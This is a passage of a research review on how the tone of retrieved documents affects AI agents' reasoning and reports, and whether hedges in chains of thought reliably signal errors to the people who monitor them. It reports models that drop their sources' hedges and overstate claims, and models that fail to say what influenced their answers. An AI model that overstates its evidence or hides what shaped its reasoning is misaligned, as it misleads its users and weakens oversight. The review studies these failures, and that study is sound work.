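Once an agent has written "I may need a second source", that sentence could itself lead to more doubt.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, tested this by changing a model's reasoning while keeping the question the same. They used three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics and science questions. Where a model had stated its answer and was about to stop, they replaced that statement with a hedged one that gave the same answer. They then measured the chance that the next word would be one like "Wait" or "But", which usually means that the model is going back over its work. The hedged replacement raised that chance by 30 to 33 percentage points in all three models. In Qwen 3 32B, a neutral replacement raised it by 9.5 points, so some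 of the increase came from inserting an unfamiliar sentence into the reasoning.

Confident wording had less effect when the researchers used it in the same way. They put confident statements in place of answers that a model had gone on to doubt, which changed the chance of a word like "Wait" by between −6 and +1 points. When they instead added a confident sentence after the original one, the models finished sooner, but a neutral sentence produced about half of that effect. Hedges seem to restart a model's reasoning more easily than confident wording stops it.

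Most of the extra reasoning in these models is unproductive. In 84% to 89% of ordinary runs, they proposed only one answer, but they proposed it about five to nine times on average. The extra work gpt-4.1 did after reading hesitant documents was similarly unproductive.

Cheng and colleagues also found an activation direction for confidence. Steering against it from partway through a run lengthened the remaining reasoning by about 2,500 tokens on average, while steering along it shortened the reasoning by about 1,300. Accuracy hardly changed. In a separate test, steering also changed how sure the models sounded when they stated their answers. A document that lowered this internal confidence could therefore cause both hedged thoughts and a longer run, even if the hedges themselves had no effect. The replacement test shows that hedged wording can also have its own effect. But none of these models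 was searching or reading retrieved pages.

How much feedback matters depends on how much of the hesitation carries over from one thought to the next. Let e_n be the extra hedging in thought number n, d the amount that the document adds each time, and k the share that carries over. Then

e_{n+1} = d + k·e_n,

which levels off at d / (1 − k) if k is below 1. If the document adds 2 percentage points of hedging to each thought and half carries over, the extra hedging settles at 4 points. If 80% carries over, it settles at 10. Only if k is 1 or more does the hesitation keep growing. No one appears to have measured k in an agent.

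The evidence of feedback is firmer for mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came up. They then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were also affected. However, earlier mistakes did not affect models that reasoned before answering. If hedges worked the same way, feedback would be weakest in reasoning models, but Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a hedge can still prolong those models' reasoning.

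Feedback should also take time to build up, but one study of long agent sessions found a different pattern. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut off real sessions between people and coding agents at various points and asked the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler with the same length and number of turns. A model might choose Python after a real session but say it has no preferences after filler.

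In one representative session, 17 of 23 models moved away from their usual assistant manner by at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The change was often present at the first measurement and did not build up steadily. Unrelated sessions had a comparable effect. This pattern fits better with a model that quickly infers what kind of text it is in than with one whose style gradually reinforces itself. But the sessions contained users' messages, tool results and the model's own replies, and the comparison with filler cannot show which of these changed the style.

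### The pull of a trained style

Training works against all four mechanisms, because it gives a model habits that don't depend on what it has just read. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared five models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output with five ordinary models. On 100 tasks, the reasoning models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences, compared with 14.4 for the others, and spent a larger share of them expressing uncertainty and changing approach, without reading any hesitant documents. Venhoff and colleagues could increase or reduce both habits by steering the models' activations, so the habits are not fixed, but a document would need to affect the activations in a similar way to change them.

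A model can also return to its trained style after a prompt has changed it. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tracked three models over 100 turns after prompting them to be sarcastic or cold. The sarcastic models became less hostile and the cold ones became warmer, as each moved back towards its default style. If the effect of a direct instruction to be cold fades, the influence of one hesitant page may fade too.

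The subject of the conversation may affect how well the default holds. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that a model's activations stayed within the range typical of an assistant during simulated coding and writing conversations, but moved further from it in conversations about therapy and philosophy. However, Ding and colleagues found clear changes of style after real coding sessions, so the result offers only limited reassurance about agents that do routine research. The findings may differ because *The Assistant Axis* measured activations, while Ding and colleagues measured replies.

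Reasoning seems particularly hard to restyle on request. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* found that models follow instructions about their reasoning less often than instructions about their answers, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports success rates of 0.1% to 15.4% for reasoning across 13 models. These results don't test whether reasoning drifts without instructions, so a model that can't change its reasoning style on request may still pick up the tone of a document.

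### From the page to the thought

No published study appears to have traced a document's tone through a model's activations and into the tone of its reasoning. Shih and colleagues traced the authority of a claim as far as the model's answer. Braun and colleagues started from activations they had changed themselves, as did Cheng and colleagues.

The closest experiment is about language, not tone. Li, Xu and Xie (2025), in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, translated questions and the passages needed to answer them into English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. They kept the question, instructions and worked examples in one language and changed only the language of the retrieved passages. They tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

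In one comparison, models were supposed to respond in Chinese. They did so 92.0% of the time when the retrieved passages were in Chinese, but only 68.4% of the time when the passages were in English. The models often began reasoning in the right language and switched partway through. Many of the responses in the wrong language still had the right content, so the models had apparently understood the passages. This shows that the form of a retrieved text can change the form of a model's reasoning, even when the facts stay the same.

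But when the models switched languages, they usually switched to English, even if the passages were in Arabic or Russian. Li and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of English in the models' training. The foreign passages seem to have made the models less likely to stay in the language they were supposed to use, and the models then defaulted to English.

Tone might work the same way. An oddly worded document, whether hesitant or overly certain, could make an agent fall back on its usual hesitancy. Zhou and Wang can't rule this out because they had no neutral rewrite for comparison.

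## Why do hedges often disappear instead of being copied?

In many experiments, language models wrote something more certain than their source, so they do not simply imitate what they read. For example, an agent might read "it appears that she was born on 4 March 1961" in a biography of Elena Marsh and report only that she was born on that date. A hedge can go missing when a model rewrites a sentence, summarises a document, combines several documents into a report, or saves a note for later.

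### Rewriting a single sentence

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested single sentences, where a model has little reason to leave anything out. They gave five models 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models paraphrased every sentence, and also rewrote the findings in the style of The New York Times and the radiology sentences for patients. Another model, gpt-5.4-mini, then judged whether each rewrite or its original sounded more certain, without labels showing which was which.

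Paraphrasing changed the apparent certainty of 37.5% to 64.0% of the scientific findings, depending on the model, and 24.3% to 38.3% of the radiology sentences. In the news versions, it changed up to 75.3%. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. For example, a radiologist named a chronic lung disease as one possible reason for extra space behind a patient's breastbone, but the paraphrase by Alibaba's Qwen3 8B gave the disease as the reason.

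How certain a sentence sounds is partly a matter of opinion. When 129 people rated 240 of the pairs, they agreed only weakly. But gpt-5.4-mini's verdicts matched the average human rating better than a typical person's did, so the overall percentages are probably more reliable than any single verdict.

The effect can build up. After one paraphrase, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences, and after five successive paraphrases the figure was 40%. If each round had independently raised a fifth of the remaining sentences, it would have been

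1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%,

so some sentences seem to resist the change. For the scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. An agent that repeatedly condenses its own notes takes a similar step each time.

These results could also arise if models pull every sentence towards their own usual tone, without favouring certainty as such. Suppose a model's usual tone is 0.8 on a scale of certainty from 0 to 1, and it moves each sentence halfway there. A hesitant sentence at 0.3 would rise to 0.55, and an over-certain one at 0.95 would fall to 0.875. The model would weaken both hedges and boosters, but in a collection of mostly cautious sentences, certainty would rise more often than it fell. Scientists and radiologists write cautiously, and Belem and colleagues chose half of the radiology sentences because they contained phrases such as "suggests". Testing models on over-certain sentences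 would show whether they remove words like "undoubtedly" as readily as words like "perhaps".

### Summaries of scientific papers

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading scientific and medical journals. Human coders marked whether each text drew a broad conclusion. A conclusion counted as broad if it described a whole category instead of the people studied ("parental warmth is protective"), put a past result into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

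Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 drew a broad conclusion. When simply asked to summarize them, ChatGPT-4o drew one in 65 summaries and Llama 3.3 70B in 89. The summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo and three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts in this respect, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest of the three, still drew a broad conclusion in 40. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

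For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee had a human comparison, because experts had already summarised the same articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The expert summaries were about as restrained as the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds are not probabilities. If 20% of the expert summaries had drawn a broad conclusion, the odds would be 0.25, and the models' odds would be

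0.25 × 4.85 ≈ 1.21,

which corresponds to 55% of summaries, or less than three times as many. The experts were also writing for other experts, so a university press office might have compared less favourably with the models.

This study measured the scope of claims, not their hedges. The broadened claims often still contained words such as "suggests" or "may". A model could turn "the drug may have helped these patients" into "the drug may help patients", which keeps the hedge but drops the limit to the patients studied. Counting hedge words would therefore miss other kinds of qualification that disappear.

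### Reports that combine many sources

A research agent has to weigh documents that disagree. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven research agents on 125 questions from four datasets. They call a claim smoothed if it is drawn from several pieces of evidence and has some support among them, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants.

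Their scoring method first uses a language model to pick out a report's main conclusions, with all their qualifications. For each conclusion, one agent searches the cited documents for support and another searches for limits and counterevidence. The method sorts their findings by topic, so that findings about the same part of the claim are together. GPT-5 then rates from 1 to 5 how much the claim would have to change to fit the evidence. A claim scores 1 if it can stand as written, 2 if it needs a caveat, and 3 if it needs a change to something important, such as its scope or confidence. It scores 4 if it needs to be much narrower or openly mixed, and 5 if it needs replacing.

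One claim that scored 5 was that an innovation "fundamentally resolves" a problem with uneven data while strictly preserving privacy. According to the cited documents, the method could reduce both problems but eliminated neither.

The table gives the range across the four datasets.

| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% | 1–3% |
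| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu (open model) | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST (open model) | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

The order of the systems is more dependable than the exact percentages. Two people scored 73 of the claims, and GPT-5 was within one point of the first person's score 93% of the time. But of the claims that GPT-5 scored 3 or more, that person scored only 62% that high. GPT-5 also exaggerated the differences between systems. On this sample, it scored Luna and Gemini 1.33 points apart, while the person scored them 0.75 points apart. GPT-5 might have favoured Luna and Sol because they come from the same company, but judges from Google and Anthropic ranked the three systems in the sample in the same order.

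Smoothing over disagreement between documents is different from dropping a hedge. A report could keep every "perhaps" in one document and still mislead by ignoring another that disagrees. For an agent, this may be more serious than losing a hedge, because disagreement between sources is usually a better reason for doubt than the wording of any one of them.

### When the sources get worse

If models passed on doubt well, their answers should sound less certain when their sources are poor. Algoverse's *BLUFF-1000* tests this with 500 questions, each with one clear and one ambiguous set of sources. This reverses the paired-document design by varying the quality of the evidence instead of its tone. Across seven models, hedging did not match the quality of the sources. The abstract describes this result as an initial indication, which seems right for a new and fairly small test.

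One of its measures also has a drawback. The Verbal Uncertainty Index combines two figures: P, the share of hedged answers that are wrong, and R, the share of wrong answers that are hedged. Suppose that the sources conflict so badly that a model can be right only half the time, and that it sensibly hedges every answer. Then P is 0.5 and R is 1, and the combined score is

2PR / (P + R) = 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67.

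The model loses a third of the marks because half of its hedged answers happened to be right. A model can therefore score low because it judged weak evidence well. The benchmark also measures how much a model's hedging and confidence change between the two sets of sources, and that measure does not have this problem.

### Notes saved for later

Agents that work for a long time can't keep everything in context, so many save short notes and retrieve them later. Some memory products use a language model to extract standalone facts from a conversation and store only those. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) compares two of these products, mem0 and LangMem, with a control that stored each message word for word.

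A user mentioned in passing that a colleague called Alice had become an administrator. Both products stored the promotion as an unqualified fact for all five phrasings of the remark, while the control never did.

The remarks were casual, and none contained a word like "probably", though Kwon describes them as hedged. The test counted a note as flat if it no longer showed that the information came from a user. Flat notes had therefore lost the attribution, which works as an evidential. The control was almost certain to pass because it stored every message with a speaker label.

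A smaller test with a third product, Zep, did use real hedges. Across twelve invented people, Zep never turned "probably" into a flat fact. But it stated rumours as fact for eleven of them and dropped the attribution for all twelve, though it also kept the original messages. In these tests, a hedge on the claim itself survived better than an indication of its source. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) deals with a subtler cue, the verb form that marks a situation as temporary, as in "she is living in Leeds" compared with "she lives in Leeds".

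A flat note can also remain in memory after the fact it records has stopped being true. In another test, Alice really had been an administrator but no longer was. When the same conversation mentioned the change, mem0 and LangMem both updated their notes, and the agent made no mistakes in 16 requests. When the conversation did not mention it, both products kept the old fact, and the agent wrongly granted 69% and 75% of the requests. A flat note gives an agent less reason to check than an attributed one, though an attribution alone would not have shown that the fact was out of date.

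### What agents did with flat and hedged notes

Kwon then put differently worded notes directly into an agent's context. The agent decided whether to grant Alice access to files, refuse it, or refer the request to a person. Every note wrongly implied that she was an administrator. The table shows how often five models granted access that she should not have had. An agent that fully believed the note would do so 81% of the time, rather than always, because some requests needed higher clearance than an administrator has.

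| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Attributed to an official record | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Rumour | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
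| Never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most hedges made the agents much more careful, but "reportedly" had almost no effect. The newer GPT-5.4 did better, wrongly granting only 5% of requests on average across three hearsay phrasings that included "reportedly". These agents could refer a doubtful request to a person with little downside, so granting it was a poor choice.

Kwon concludes that agents respond to the confidence of the wording, not its source. The results support only part of this. The unhedged statement already produced the highest rate a believing agent could reach, so an official source could not raise it further. The test could only show whether a weaker source lowered the rate, which happened for Haiku. The source made a clear difference in the experiments by Ni and by Kumar and Chopra, which left more room for an increase.

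When a flat note wrongly gave Alice too little clearance, all three models tested refused every legitimate request, so the agents were not simply inclined to say yes. Adding "probably" to the note prevented this in Sonnet and Llama but not in GPT-4o mini. Kwon also tested an agent that approved expenses using a note that overstated the budget. GPT-4o mini overspent just as often when that note said "probably" as when it was flat, so a hedge that works in one task may fail in another.

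A second source of information helped more than any wording. Kwon gave three models the false note and access to a staff directory that listed Alice's correct clearance. None of them wrongly granted access or referred a request to a person. Agents that were only told to distrust the note referred every request, even when the note was right, because they had nothing to check it against. The directory was always correct in this test, so the results don't show what agents would do if both sources were unreliable.

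One person carried out this work, using a small number of invented scenarios and running the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. Each percentage therefore describes those scenarios and is not an estimate for agents in general. A partial rerun with more randomness gave a similar pattern. Kwon's next study shows that results from a small set can be misleading. Changing the form of stored notes made a difference of 3.7 percentage points on ten claims about office work, and about 15 points on sixty more varied claims.

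### Possible explanations

The simplest explanation is that models drop hedges when they condense text, because a sentence still makes sense without them. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested this by asking models to condense notes under increasingly tight limits. Under the looser limits, the strongest model kept every expression of doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to fit eight notes into 25 words. Of the claims whose doubt was a remark in brackets, it kept 21% with the doubt, stored 28% as bare facts and dropped the rest. Tight limits therefore do remove hedges, but the form of a hedge also matters, since doubt in labelled fields survived better than doubt in brackets.

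Compression can't fully explain why hedges disappear. Belem and colleagues asked for paraphrases, which didn't need to be shorter than the originals. Among the research systems, QUEST had some of the least material to condense but the second-highest rate of severely overstated claims. Within each system, the number of documents a report cited was almost unrelated to how much the report smoothed its claims.

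An agent may also never have read the hedge. Singha Roy and colleagues found that Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited in one dataset, and Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, both relied on search results, which usually give short extracts. Giving the models the full text of the documents they had cited lowered Luna's average score only from 1.95 to 1.80, and Sonnet 5's from 2.54 to 2.38. When the researchers also told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the scores fell to 1.52 and 1.78. A model apparently needs to see the hedge and also have a reason to keep it.

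A model can imitate the tone of the genre it is writing in instead of the tone of its source. In the news versions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 adopted phrases typical of science journalism, such as "researchers have discovered", which presented tentative results as established. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano mostly kept the original "we find" and changed the certainty less often. These observations come from reading the outputs, not from a controlled test. A question can also invite a firm verdict. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising.

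Training may reward decisiveness. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested models from 2023 and found that base models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more hedges than boosters (expressions of certainty), while the versions with preference training did the opposite. The paper also examined a reward model, which scores replies so that training can favour the better ones. On average, plain replies scored 4.03, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. But these replies were only opening phrases such as "I think it's", with no answer after them, so a hedge in a complete answer might lower the score less.

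The human judgements behind such training showed a much smaller bias. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the replies that annotators preferred and 5.02% of those they rejected. If there were equally many of each, a reply with a hedge was the preferred one about

4.47 / (4.47 + 5.02) ≈ 47%

of the time. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected replies, so the annotators seem to have favoured plain statements over any expression of confidence or doubt. A reward model could have amplified this small difference, but Zhou and colleagues did not test whether it causes models to drop hedges from documents. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that preference training is to blame for overgeneralisation, without testing it.

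Current models still give most of their wrong answers without a hedge. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge was a weak sign of error. These were the models' own answers, so the result shows how they generally write, not how they treat a source.

If plain wording is what a trained model finds most probable, removing the randomness from its output should remove more hedges. Belem and colleagues found that certainty did rise more often when models always chose the most probable token. But Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so the disagreement is unresolved. This makes it hard to know whether Kwon's memory products would lose more or fewer attributions at another temperature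 setting.

### How this fits with imitation

A model that drops a source's hedges may still add hedges of its own. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 essays by four models with 150 by people. Phrases that sounded hesitant without pointing to any particular gap in the evidence were twice as common in the models' essays. The models' instructions to engage honestly with uncertainty may account for some of these phrases. Still, a report can contain many hedges unrelated to its sources, so the number of hedges alone does not show how much of a source's doubt has survived.

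Doubt from a document could also affect how an agent works without appearing in its report. gpt-4.1 did extra work after reading hesitant documents, which is consistent with doubt affecting the work. But Zhou and Wang scored whether its answers were right, not how certain they sounded.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and found that a model's confidence in its final answer rose as its reasoning converged on that answer, at almost the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. This suggests that by the time a model answers, it may rely more on its settled reasoning than on its initial doubts, which could explain why hedges disappear. However, the study measured token probabilities rather than wording.

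Confident wording may also pass into a report more easily than doubtful wording. If an over-certain biography says Marsh was "undoubtedly" born on a given date, the model can drop that word and still state the date plainly. If it drops "perhaps" from the hesitant biography, it makes the date sound more certain than the source did. So a model that removed both words equally often would keep most of the confidence but little of the doubt.

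The same may not hold during reasoning. Cheng and colleagues found that hedges restarted a model's work more easily than confident statements ended it. Hedges could therefore have more influence than confident statements on how long an agent works, but less on what it finally writes.

No published study appears to have measured the tone of both an agent's reasoning and its final report after it read paired documents. The closest evidence comes from the explanations that Kwon's agents wrote before each decision. When the note said that Alice was "reportedly" an administrator, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the weakness of the evidence in 18 of the 19 cases where it granted access, so the doubt appeared in its reasoning but did not change the decision. GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned it when they granted access, and they often rewrote "reportedly an admin" as "an admin". This evidence is limited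 because Kwon classified the explanations with a keyword search and the agents made decisions instead of writing reports. The experiment does not show how Sonnet would have worded its conclusion for a reader.

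## Can a reader trust the tone of a chain of thought?

Sonnet 4.6 usually mentioned the weak evidence about Alice before it granted her access, so someone reading its explanation could have stepped in. Hesitation in a model's reasoning may therefore reveal a problem that isn't apparent from its final decision. But if a model can pick up a hesitant tone from a document, its hesitation may be a poor indicator of whether it is right.

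Users routinely take a model's reasoning as evidence of deliberation, competence and confidence, according to *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026). Some software relies on a similar assumption. *TrigReason* (2026), a method for dividing work between a small reasoning model and a large one, includes a program that searches the small model's reasoning for hesitation words. Its word list comes from 960 attempts by two small models at mathematics competition problems. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a detector that uses hedging and other features, such as irregular step lengths, on the view that correct reasoning settles while incorrect reasoning wanders.

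Counting words costs almost nothing. It also works with commercial models whose providers don't reveal the token probabilities that other measures need.

### Hedges in reasoning

*SELFDOUBT* compares a model's hedging with its self-checking. If h is the number of hedges in a piece of reasoning and v is the number of checking words, such as "verify", the hedge-to-verify ratio is

h / (v + 1).

A higher ratio is meant to indicate more unresolved doubt. In the table, "perhaps", "probably" and "reportedly" count as hedges, and "check" and "verify" count as checking words.

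| Reasoning about Marsh | h | v | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The biography gives 4 March 1961. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perhaps it is 4 March 1961, and this is probably the right Elena Marsh. | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Perhaps it is 4 March 1961, and this is probably the right Elena Marsh. I'll check the birth register to verify both. | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| According to the biography, she was reportedly born on 4 March 1961. | 1 | 0 | 1 |

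The third example gets a lower ratio because it announces a check, whether or not the check happens. The fourth gets a higher ratio than the first because it accurately repeats a word from the biography. The researchers built each model's word list from ten hedges, including "reportedly" and "apparently".

They tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in science, general knowledge and logic. In 25.4% of cases the reasoning contained no hedge, and 96.1% of those answers were correct. Overall accuracy was about 80.5%, which implies that the models were also right in most of the cases where they did hedge:

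(0.805 − 0.254 × 0.961) / 0.746 ≈ 0.75.

The absence of hedges was thus a good sign that an answer was correct, but a hedge was only mild evidence of a mistake. Question difficulty probably explains much of this pattern, since models have little reason to hedge on easy questions and are unlikely to get them wrong.

One person rechecked the 54 unhedged cases that had counted as wrong and judged only 8 to be real mistakes, which would raise the accuracy from 96.1% to 99.4%. But nobody rechecked the cases that had counted as right, so the recheck could only increase the figure.

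The signal also depends heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no hedges in 53.3% of cases, and Qwen3 4B in 4.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash omitted hedges in only seven cases, and was right in four of them. For the Claude, Gemini and Grok models, the researchers saw only the provider's summary of the reasoning, which may have left out some hedges.

In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) compared right and wrong attempts by open reasoning models. On H-ARC, a set of visual grid-pattern puzzles, wrong attempts contained 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones, after adjusting for the puzzle, the model and the length of the reasoning. On Cortes, a test of reasoning about relations, the estimated difference was larger (0.82), but the 95% interval ran from 0.82 fewer to 2.45 more. Each model got only five to eight Cortes questions wrong, so a link between hedging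 and errors could be absent there or just hard to detect. Wrong attempts at Cortes were clearly more repetitive than right ones.

These hedges differ from the ones in *SELFDOUBT*. Wang's list includes "wait", "actually" and "hmm", which often mark a change of course or a habit from training rather than a weak claim. Hedging can therefore predict mistakes in two studies that count largely different words as hedges.

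### Hedges in answers

While reasoning, an agent can write "perhaps 1961", check the birth register and then drop the "perhaps". A hedge that remains in the final answer should mean that the search did not settle the matter.

*Wrong with Confidence* examined hedges only in answers, with the models' reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. Five open models answered 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version without its subject, as if someone asked "When was this architect born?" without naming Marsh. The models did not hedge 75.3% of their wrong answers. They were wrong in 64.0% of their hedged answers and 40.2% of their unhedged ones.

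To answer a question with its subject missing, a model had to guess whom or what the question was about. Yet the models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions, compared with 22.3% for the complete versions, and that difference could be due to chance.

AUROC is a common measure for comparing such signals. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The wording of answers scored 0.56 in *Wrong with Confidence*, and the hedge-to-verify ratio averaged 0.75 in *SELFDOUBT*.

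The models and questions differed, but length probably explains part of the gap. Suppose a model hedges 3% of its sentences when it is right and 20% when it is wrong. A single sentence without a hedge is then

0.97 / 0.80 ≈ 1.2

times as likely from a model that is right as from one that is wrong. For twenty sentences without a hedge, the figure is

0.97²⁰ / 0.80²⁰ ≈ 0.544 / 0.0115 ≈ 47.

The true figure would be lower because hedges tend to cluster, but a long stretch of reasoning without hedges is still much better evidence than a single answer without them. A reader who sees only an agent's report has the weaker evidence, and models often write reports that sound more certain than their sources.

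### Does hesitant wording mean low confidence?

To find out whether hesitant wording goes with low internal confidence, Gani and colleagues had a language model rate how decisive each step of a model's reasoning sounded. They compared that rating, D, with internal confidence, C, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Each step scored

1 − |D − C|,

so a step with hesitant wording (0.5) and high internal confidence (0.9) would score 0.6.

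They then compared two ordinary models with versions trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level questions, the training lowered the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B's wording from 0.80 to 0.46, while both measures of its internal confidence rose slightly. For Qwen2.5 7B, decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while one measure of internal confidence fell only from 0.91 to 0.82. The models seem to have learned hesitant wording from their training examples without becoming nearly as uncertain as they sounded.

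The reasoning sounded somewhat less decisive on harder problems. Alibaba's QwQ-32B solved 86.9% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and its reasoning scored 0.75 for decisiveness. On a set of very hard expert questions, it answered 11.2% correctly, but its reasoning still scored 0.55.

How closely tone matches confidence also depends on how researchers measure confidence. Across whole chains of thought, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence calculated from token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with how consistently a model produced the same step when it tried again. The first figure may be higher partly because token probabilities reflect the choice of words as well as the content.

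Even if a model's hedges don't mean what a person would mean by them, the model might use them consistently. For example, it might write "perhaps" whenever it is 90% sure, which would be useful to a reader who knew that. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this in the answers of 13 models on 11 datasets. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence as the share of its other attempts at the question that did not contradict that sentence. For each expression of uncertainty, they then averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that contained it.

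A word's average was fairly consistent on new questions of the same kind, but less so on other tasks. The averages for different words were close together, and much of the consistency came from the difference between hedged and plain sentences. Qwen3-32B's rankings of expressions on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.88 with plain sentences included, but only 0.27 without them. For most of the models, a reader can learn something from whether an answer contains a hedge, but little from whether the hedge is "perhaps" or "probably".

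Asking a model what influenced it is not a reliable alternative. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' reasoning. The text changed the models' answers, but the models seldom mentioned it when asked to explain the change.

### How tone affects people who check reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether tone affects people's ability to find mistakes in a model's reasoning. They showed 800 people a picture, a description of a situation, and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. The rest left out a step, contradicted itself or contained an invented detail. The researchers randomly gave each piece of reasoning a hedged, neutral or confident tone.

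Each person saw one example, said whether the reasoning contained an error, and rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but barely changed their agreement or trust. A developer who only asked users how much they trusted the system would miss this effect.

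The percentages for the three tones appear to include examples with sound reasoning, because they average 46%, while people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed examples. People wrongly reported errors in 15.5% of the sound examples, so some of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. But confident wording probably did hide some real errors, because it had its largest effect on reasoning with a missing step, where people noticed the error only 39.4% of the time overall.

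Hedged wording did not clearly help. The 3.4-point difference from neutral wording is well within the margin of error, and the neutral versions already contained mild hedges such as "likely" and "suggests".

People who missed an error in the reasoning gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. Those who found an error gave it 1.99. These were moral judgements about pictures, whereas someone checking a birth date can compare the reasoning with a source.

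### When the hedges may come from a document

If an agent picks up some of its hedges from the documents it reads, a count of its hedges partly reflects the tone of those documents. Zhou and Wang use a low self-confidence score as evidence that a document has influenced an agent, while *SELFDOUBT* uses similar words as evidence that an answer may be wrong. A "perhaps" in the agent's reasoning could be a sign of either.

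Hesitant and over-certain documents would cause different problems. Suppose an agent gets 80% of its questions right. After plain documents, it hedges in 30% of the runs it gets right and 70% of the runs it gets wrong. An unhedged run is then right with probability

(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 0.90.

Now suppose hesitant documents add a hedge to half of the runs that would otherwise have none, and over-certain documents remove every hedge from half of the runs that would otherwise have some. Suppose also that neither kind of document changes the agent's answers.

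| Documents | Runs without a hedge | Right when there is no hedge | Right when there is a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62% | 90% | 63% |
| Hesitant | 31% | 90% | 75% |
| Over-certain | 81% | 84% | 63% |

When the agent retrieves hesitant documents, its unhedged runs are as reliable as before, but there are only half as many, so a reader who checks every hedged run would spend more time checking correct answers. When it retrieves over-certain documents, the error rate in unhedged runs rises from 10% to 16%, and those are the runs a reader is most likely to accept without checking. The problem would be worse if the documents also caused mistakes, as they appear to have done in Zhou and Wang's FEVER runs, or if the agent's confident tone made people check less carefully.

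Hedges from a document can also make an agent's tone a better guide to its accuracy. If the writers hedged mainly where they were unsure, an agent that copies their hedges will sound less sure where it is more likely to be wrong.

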